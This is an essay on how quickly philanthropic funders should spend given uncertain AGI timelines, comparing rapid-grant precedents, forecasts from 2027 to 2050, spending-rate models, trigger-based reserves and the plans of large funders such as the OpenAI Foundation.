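Donors have given money quickly before. Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen and two colleagues started in April 2020, funded research on COVID-19. It made its first decisions within 48 hours and eventually gave more than $50 million through over 260 grants. In a survey of recipients, 64% said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant. Recipients have an obvious reason to give their funder credit, but the programme shows that a prepared panel can choose good scientists in days. Those scientists already had laboratories and staff, which helped. And $50 million is a twentieth of what AI safety nonprofits were spending each year by early 2026.

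In late 2020, MacKenzie Scott gave $4.2 billion to 384 organisations in four months, after her advisers had considered almost 6,500. Critics feared that such large gifts would overwhelm the recipients. The Center for Effective Philanthropy followed recipients for three years, and most reported stronger finances and few serious problems.

Scott's gifts are the best evidence that a donor can give away billions quickly, but they are weaker evidence that recipients can spend it as fast. She gave mainly to established charities, which were free to spread the money over several years. If AGI had arrived six months after her gifts, much of the money would still have been unspent. AI safety also has far fewer organisations of that size.

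The FTX Future Fund tried to give quickly. It opened in February 2022 and had committed about $132 million by the end of June, through 262 grants and investments. Cook and Corlouer counted about $31 million of its giving as work on AI risk, the most relevant field here. By April, people in effective altruism were complaining that applicants were feigning an interest in the cause to get money, and one programme offered scholarships of $50,000 with few conditions. The fund collapsed with FTX that November, before anyone could properly judge its results. The complaints show how soon easy money can attract people who mainly want the money, though they don't prove that the grants were bad. A funder in a short window would have less time to identify such applicants.

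### Plans for spending billions

Some people think the field could absorb much more money if it stopped relying on research. One 2026 proposal would put billions of dollars into mass media, advertising, lobbying and elections, since those industries are already set up to spend large sums. Its author argues that most Americans support rules for AI but don't care enough to vote on them. In one survey, 24% of voters treated AI as a priority, compared with 84% for the cost of living. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while a leading AI safety lobby group spent $310,000.

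The gap makes it plausible that the first $100 million would be valuable, but it is harder to see where several billion would go. The proposal's own examples of huge spending are $200–300 million for a Hollywood blockbuster and $1.1 billion for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign. A good film also needs more than money. A documentary about AI with an Oscar-winning director sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets.

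Funders may also run out of time. They can buy advertisements within weeks, but a film may take years, and a legislature may not pass a law before AGI arrives. Some of the largest funds couldn't support political work at all. According to Olson, Anthropic has said that its fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving.

Political work might still be the best use of a window if the heads-up made voters and politicians pay attention. Cotra hopes that a clear warning would lead companies and governments to slow down, turning one year into ten or more. A campaign for a delay should come early in the window, because success would give every other project more time.

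### How much notice is enough

How much notice a funder needs depends on what it wants to buy. The times in this table are rough judgements based on the cases above, for a funder that already has cash.

| Use of the money | What takes the time | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor households through an existing charity | Finding recipients and supplying phones | 1–3 months |
| Advertising | Preparing the message and reaching people | 1–3 months |
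| More research by existing teams | Choosing grants and doing the work | 6–12 months |
| New staff or a change in the law | Recruitment, or negotiation and votes | 1–2 years |
| New organisations, factories and stockpiles | Building them and making them work | 2 years or more |

A few weeks' notice would be almost useless for AI safety, though it might allow some cash transfers. Six months is about the shortest notice that would let AI safety funders do much, and even then they would need to have cash available and know whom to fund. With a year or more, they could hire people and try to change policy. Donors whose wealth is in shares they can't yet sell would need extra notice in each case, equal to the time left on the restriction.

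The window for using the money after a warning might be short. Cook and Corlouer guess it would last half a year, with a range from one month to two years. Cotra talks of six, twelve or eighteen months between a clear alarm and superintelligence, and says her plan to use AI for safety work fails if the change takes only days or weeks.

Even six months wouldn't be long enough to spend everything well. If funders had $100 billion and spent a tenth of it in that time, as Cook and Corlouer assume, they would be spending at twenty times the field's rate in early 2026. The last dollar would do about a twentieth as much good as it did at the early 2026 rate, by the rule that each doubling of the spending rate halves effectiveness.

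A usable heads-up has to be both recognisable and long enough. If a funder thinks it has a 50% chance of recognising one in time, and a 50% chance that the window would then last at least six months, the chance of a usable heads-up is only 25%. In the first two-period example, with a 10% chance of AGI and 5% growth, the chance of a usable heads-up had to be above 55% for holding money to be better than spending it.

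## What is lost if AGI comes late, and plans that allow for it

A foundation that spends everything because it expects AGI in 2027 will have no money left if AGI still hasn't arrived by 2050. Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years, so the foundation's estimate of that risk depends on which forecast it trusts.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050 and beyond

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave dates for an "automated coder" in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The website Metaculus collects public forecasts on two sets of tests, one much harder than the other. The latest date in the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of AI experts and of people with a record of accurate forecasting.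 Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarises the survey's definition of AGI.

| Forecast | What AI has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Code so well that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work | 2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo), 2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | Pass several mostly written tests and learn an old video game | 2028 |
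| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | Pass for human in a long conversation, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Beat a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The dates in the last row apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Together, the dates and that probability imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so a foundation that trusts this panel should expect that AGI probably won't arrive by then.

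The shortest timelines have since become much shorter. In August, AI Futures Project moved its dates only slightly earlier. But on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, the milestone closest to AGI, before 2028.

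Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by a speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though several rely on information about one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

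Other people think AGI within a few years is very unlikely. The 2023 essay on transformative AGI mentioned earlier put the chance by 2043 below 1%. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from late 2025, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that getting another improvement as large as the step between GPT generations from reinforcement learning (training AI by rewarding successful attempts) would take a million times the computing power xAI used to train Grok 4. The post also cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought current approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

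Part of that case is out of date. The post ridiculed Anthropic's chief executive for predicting that AI would write 90% of code, and several chief executives now claim that it does at their own companies. Ord's estimate covers one training method and doesn't rule out progress through others. A commenter also pointed out that an expert who answers "unlikely" may still think the chance is 10%.

Forecasts have moved in both directions. Metaculus's date for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, but in 2026 forecasts shifted toward earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that none seemed especially reliable. The annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee notes that, by the report's own scoring, only two of its ten predictions for the previous year came fully true.

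Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, yet they urgently call for a slowdown. A funder that spends everything on a successful campaign to pause AI will help make AGI late and then have no money left for research during the pause.

### What a funder who has spent everything gives up

Forgone investment growth is the easiest loss to calculate. $1 invested from 2026 to 2050 grows to $3.2 at 5% a year after inflation, or $9.8 at 10%. If the good done rises with the square root of spending, 3.2 times as much money does only 1.8 times as much good, and 9.8 times as much does 3.1 times as much good.

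Spending everything within a few years sacrifices more than investment growth. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, earns 5% a year and is the only funder in its field. It can spend the money evenly over three years, at $350 million a year, or over 24 years, at $69 million a year. The table assumes that the good done each year equals the square root of that year's spending in millions of dollars, and that money is worthless after AGI.

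| Plan | AGI after 3 years | AGI after 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Spend over 3 years | 56 | 56 |
| Spend over 24 years | 25 | 199 |

The fast plan does more than twice as much good if AGI comes early, but the slow plan does about three and a half times as much if it comes late. If these are the only two possibilities, the fast plan is better on average only when the chance of early AGI is above 82%.

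A funder that has spent everything also misses opportunities that arise later. In 2001, no charity could have sent cash to thousands of remote Kenyan households by phone. The payment service M-Pesa opened there in 2007, and GiveDirectly was using it within a few years. In 2011, no donor could buy a malaria vaccine for routine use, but the World Health Organization recommended one in 2021 and a second, cheaper one in 2023. In AI safety, a funder in 2016 could not have paid anyone to test today's kind of language model, because researchers published the underlying design only in 2017.

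These are hand-picked successes, so they don't show how often such opportunities appear. They also depended on people who spent early. Work on the first malaria vaccine began in the 1980s, and if every donor had saved their money for a better opportunity, there might have been no vaccine to buy. A funder who keeps some money for later can benefit from such discoveries only if somebody pays for the early work.

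Organisations may also collapse when a burst of money ends. Suppose a foundation adds $350 million a year to a field that otherwise spends $1 billion a year, about what AI safety nonprofits were spending in early 2026. If the foundation stops after three years, the field loses about a quarter of its income. Reducing the grants to three-quarters, half and then a quarter of the original amount over the next three years would cost another $525 million. The foundation would have to set that money aside from the start, leaving less to spend during the burst.

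Global health suffered a much larger loss of funding in 2025, when the American government dismantled its aid agency, USAID. Many programmes stopped within weeks, and private donors replaced only part of the money. The cuts had nothing to do with AGI, but they show how hard it is for other funders to replace a large one that leaves suddenly.

A funder who spent early loses less from a late AGI if the money went to slow interventions, because their benefits then have longer to build up. Front-loading into slow interventions therefore hedges against a late AGI, unlike front-loading into fast ones.

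### Patience and the chance of AGI

Philip Trammell, the economist who criticised Cook and Corlouer's model, is known for arguing that philanthropists should be more patient than other investors. Most people would rather have benefits sooner, so they demand a reward for lending, which pushes up interest rates. A donor who cares as much about people in 2100 as about people today can collect that reward without minding the wait.

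Trammell also considers how donors affect each other. Impatient donors will spend on the present anyway, so patient donors can invest now and spend later, when the impatient donors have run down their funds.

A simple case shows how AGI changes this argument. With logarithmic returns, the best share of capital to spend each year equals the funder's yearly discount rate, whatever its investments earn. A patient donor whose only reason to discount is a 1% yearly chance of losing the fund should spend 1% a year. An impatient donor who also counts good as 4% less valuable for each year of delay should spend about 5%. If there is also a 5% yearly chance that AGI arrives and makes money useless, the patient donor should spend about 6% and the impatient one just under 10%, because both would lose the benefit of waiting if AGI came before they spent the money.

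Caring about the distant future doesn't settle how fast to spend either. Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes "patient" longtermists, who think the most important time to act lies well ahead, from "urgent" ones, who think it is close. He points out that patient longtermists need not be less willing to spend now, since they could fund research or train people whose work will be more valuable later. He guessed that both groups should spend more at the margin, though he thought the answer depended on messy facts about what there was to fund.

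### Whether other donors will still be there

People who favour spending quickly can reply that all these losses occur only if AGI comes late. In that case the immediate danger has passed, and other donors will still have money for whatever comes next.

The first part of this reply is true, but a late AGI may still be the more likely outcome. Commenters on the post about the AI bubble disagreed about how much weight to give that possibility. One thought a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was enough to justify current spending on AI safety, even after counting what the money could have done in the other 90% of cases. Another replied that this depends on how long AGI might then take and what else might go wrong in the meantime, and mentioned pessimistic estimates that put the risk of other catastrophes at 1–2% a year. Over 24 years, that adds up to a 21–38% chance, and a funder who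 had spent everything on AI would have nothing left to address that risk.

AI spending can also do harm if AGI is further away than its funders think. A third commenter gave the example of a campaign that succeeds in restricting AI that would never have become dangerous but would have helped medical research. Spending more on such a campaign increases the loss.

The second part of the reply is stronger, especially for small donors. If other people already give so much that one donor's money doesn't change the returns, that donor loses only the investment growth by spending everything in three years. In the earlier example, the fast plan would give such a donor $1.05 billion's worth of grants whenever AGI came. The slow plan would give $207 million's worth if AGI came after three years and $1.66 billion's worth if it came after 24. The fast plan is then better if the chance of early AGI is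 above 42%, compared with 82% for a foundation that is the only funder in its field.

But the other donors may be poorest if AGI comes late, because disappointing AI progress would push down the AI shares that many of them hold. If giving to a field fell by 80%, an extra dollar would do five times as much good under logarithmic returns. A foundation that wants to insure against a late AGI should therefore hold at least part of its reserve outside AI companies, even though one saving for the intelligence explosion has reason to hold AI shares.

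### Plans between the extremes

A funder can let its spending rate follow its forecast. With logarithmic returns, no warning and money that is worthless after AGI, the best share of capital to spend this year is

1 / (1 + D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …)

where D₁ is the chance that AGI has not arrived after one year, reduced by 3% for other reasons to discount the future, D₂ is the same for two years with two such reductions, and so on. The sum is the number of years the funder expects to have left, with later years counting for less. The table assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year within each forecast.

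| Forecast | Share to spend this year |
|---|---|
| Even odds of AGI within 2 years | 31% |
| Even odds of AGI within 24 years | 6% |
| Equal trust in both forecasts | 10% |

The funder who trusts both forecasts equally should spend 10%, much closer to the slow forecast's rate than to the fast one's, because the slow forecast accounts for most of the years in which it might need money. If two years pass without AGI, the fast forecast becomes less credible and the best rate falls to 8%. These figures are similar to those in Cook's check with uncertain inputs.

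This plan needs no alarm and leaves the funder with money if AGI is late. Its weakness is that forecasts change suddenly. In the table, a funder that came to trust only the fast forecast would have to triple its grants in a year. If the forecast then moved back, charities that had hired staff with those grants would suffer. The funder could limit the damage by moving only a third of the way to its new spending rate each year, but it would then respond too slowly if AGI were two years away.

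Another option is a reserve that the funder releases when certain signals appear. The trustees might set aside 40% of their capital and agree now to release a quarter of that reserve each time one of four signals appears. One signal might be that two independent groups find AI has at least doubled the speed of research at a leading company. Each false alarm would release only a tenth of the capital. Agreeing on the signals early also makes it harder for nervous trustees to keep asking for more evidence.

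METR's recent estimate shows how such a rule could go wrong. Suppose a foundation had promised to release money once AI made progress at a leading company 1.5 times as fast. METR's central estimate of 1.7 meets that threshold, but the low end of its range doesn't, so the trustees would still be arguing about whether the rule had been triggered. They should therefore decide beforehand whose estimate counts and whether to use its middle or its lower end. They should also set an expiry date, so that the reserve returns to ordinary grants if the threshold hasn't been met by, say, 2035.

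Funders can also prepare grants before they know whether they will need them. The earlier proposal to spend billions on media and politics came from the blog The Counterfactual. A commenter there suggested starting by asking a large funder for $1 million to run trials and focus groups, then returning in six months with a plan for spending $100 million. If there is a 20% chance that the funder will ever use the plan, the preparation pays for itself when it makes the $100 million at least 5% more effective.

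Prepared grants become outdated as staff leave and prices or laws change, so somebody has to update them every year. Having them ready also makes it tempting to start early. A charity that has planned a $100 million expansion and found the people to run it will want the money now, and if the plan is good, the funder may have little reason to refuse.

The Counterfactual also proposes billion-dollar prizes for solving important technical problems in AI safety. A prize costs the funder little until somebody wins it, so the money stays available if nobody does. But researchers need salaries before they have solved anything, and judges may be unable to tell whether a method for controlling very powerful AI really works. The Counterfactual's other suggestion is an endowment, which would keep the field running for years without new donations. Paying an organisation $1 million a year for 24 years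 would take about $14.5 million at 5% growth. Most of that would still be unspent if AGI came in three years, a risk that the organisation would bear instead of the foundation.

Finally, donors can hand their money to outside trustees. This protects the money if a donor later changes their mind, and it can separate decisions about timing from the interests of an AI company. The donor might require the trustees to spend at least 5% a year and everything by 2045, while letting them go faster if they judge AGI to be near. Trustees can be too cautious, though, because they may face more blame for wasting billions on a false alarm than for missing a real one, which people might not survive. Even independent trustees can't quickly spend a gift of shares that they can't yet sell.

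### Proposals for funders outside AI

In August 2026, a grantmaker who funds alternatives to meat argued that people working on animal welfare and global health were not preparing enough for AGI. The grantmaker thought there was at least a 50% chance of transformative AI within one to six years and was about 70% confident in some version of the argument. Funders in these fields were preparing for a large influx of AI wealth, and some had raised their spending in 2026 to make the later increase less abrupt. But few were asking how AI would change the problems they worked on.

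The main advice was to make more grants that would still be useful if AGI came soon. For example, if AI is about to speed up research on cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, scientists may solve the technical problems without much help from donors. Governments would still have to let companies sell the meat, so a funder might move money from laboratory research to changing the rules. That work keeps some of its value if AGI is late, because cultivated meat will need legal approval whenever it is ready.

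The grantmaker also recommended looking for unusual projects that would do ten to a hundred times as much good as an ordinary grant if AGI came soon. A project that does ten times as much good in that case and none otherwise is better than the ordinary grant if the chance of early AGI is above 10%. At a 25% chance, it does two and a half times as much good on average. These multiples are guesses, and a funder should be suspicious of a project that looks good only because someone assumed an enormous benefit.

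The remaining suggestions cost little and don't require a foundation to spend its endowment early. Grantmakers could follow AI closely enough to notice a turning point, use AI tools to investigate many more grants, and get to know people who work on AI policy. They would then have less to learn if everyone had to drop what they were doing and help. Most of these steps would improve their grants even if AGI took decades.

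### What the large funders are doing

Coefficient Giving has chosen to give faster without emptying its fund. It directed a little over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and 2025 was the first year it directed more than $1 billion. For 2026, it has allocated $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations alone. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to donate a share of their wealth, but reports of the pledge include no schedule for spending it.

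The OpenAI Foundation is the largest of these funders. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, almost all of it in OpenAI shares or rights to them, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It granted about $41 million that year. After its March 2026 pledge, it approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. That is a very fast increase for a foundation with few staff, but it is too early to know how good the grants were.

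The OpenAI Foundation says on its website that it wants to "move with the urgency of a startup" and to build programmes whose progress compounds over time. Its three priority programmes cover disease research, resilience to AI's risks, and help for charities and communities. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes a first $100 million of life-science grants to help prevent and treat diseases such as Alzheimer's, and a newer programme on jobs. Much of this work would pay off over years or decades, so it would lose some of its value if AGI came in 2027 and made money and medicine plentiful.

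The foundation also committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience in October 2025, but WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation gave no time frame. Spread over five years, that would be $5 billion a year, or 3% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025. Over twenty-five years, it would be 0.6% a year, the same rate as the $1 billion pledge.

Davidmanheim thinks the foundation should provisionally plan to spend everything within a decade, since OpenAI itself expects AGI within five years. At 5% growth, that would take more than $20 billion a year. A funder who weighted the table's early and late forecasts equally would spend about $16 billion this year, and one who trusted only the late forecast would spend nearly $10 billion. The foundation may have good reasons to give less while it hires staff and finds ways to sell its shares, but even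 a belief that AGI is decades away wouldn't justify staying at $1 billion a year for long.
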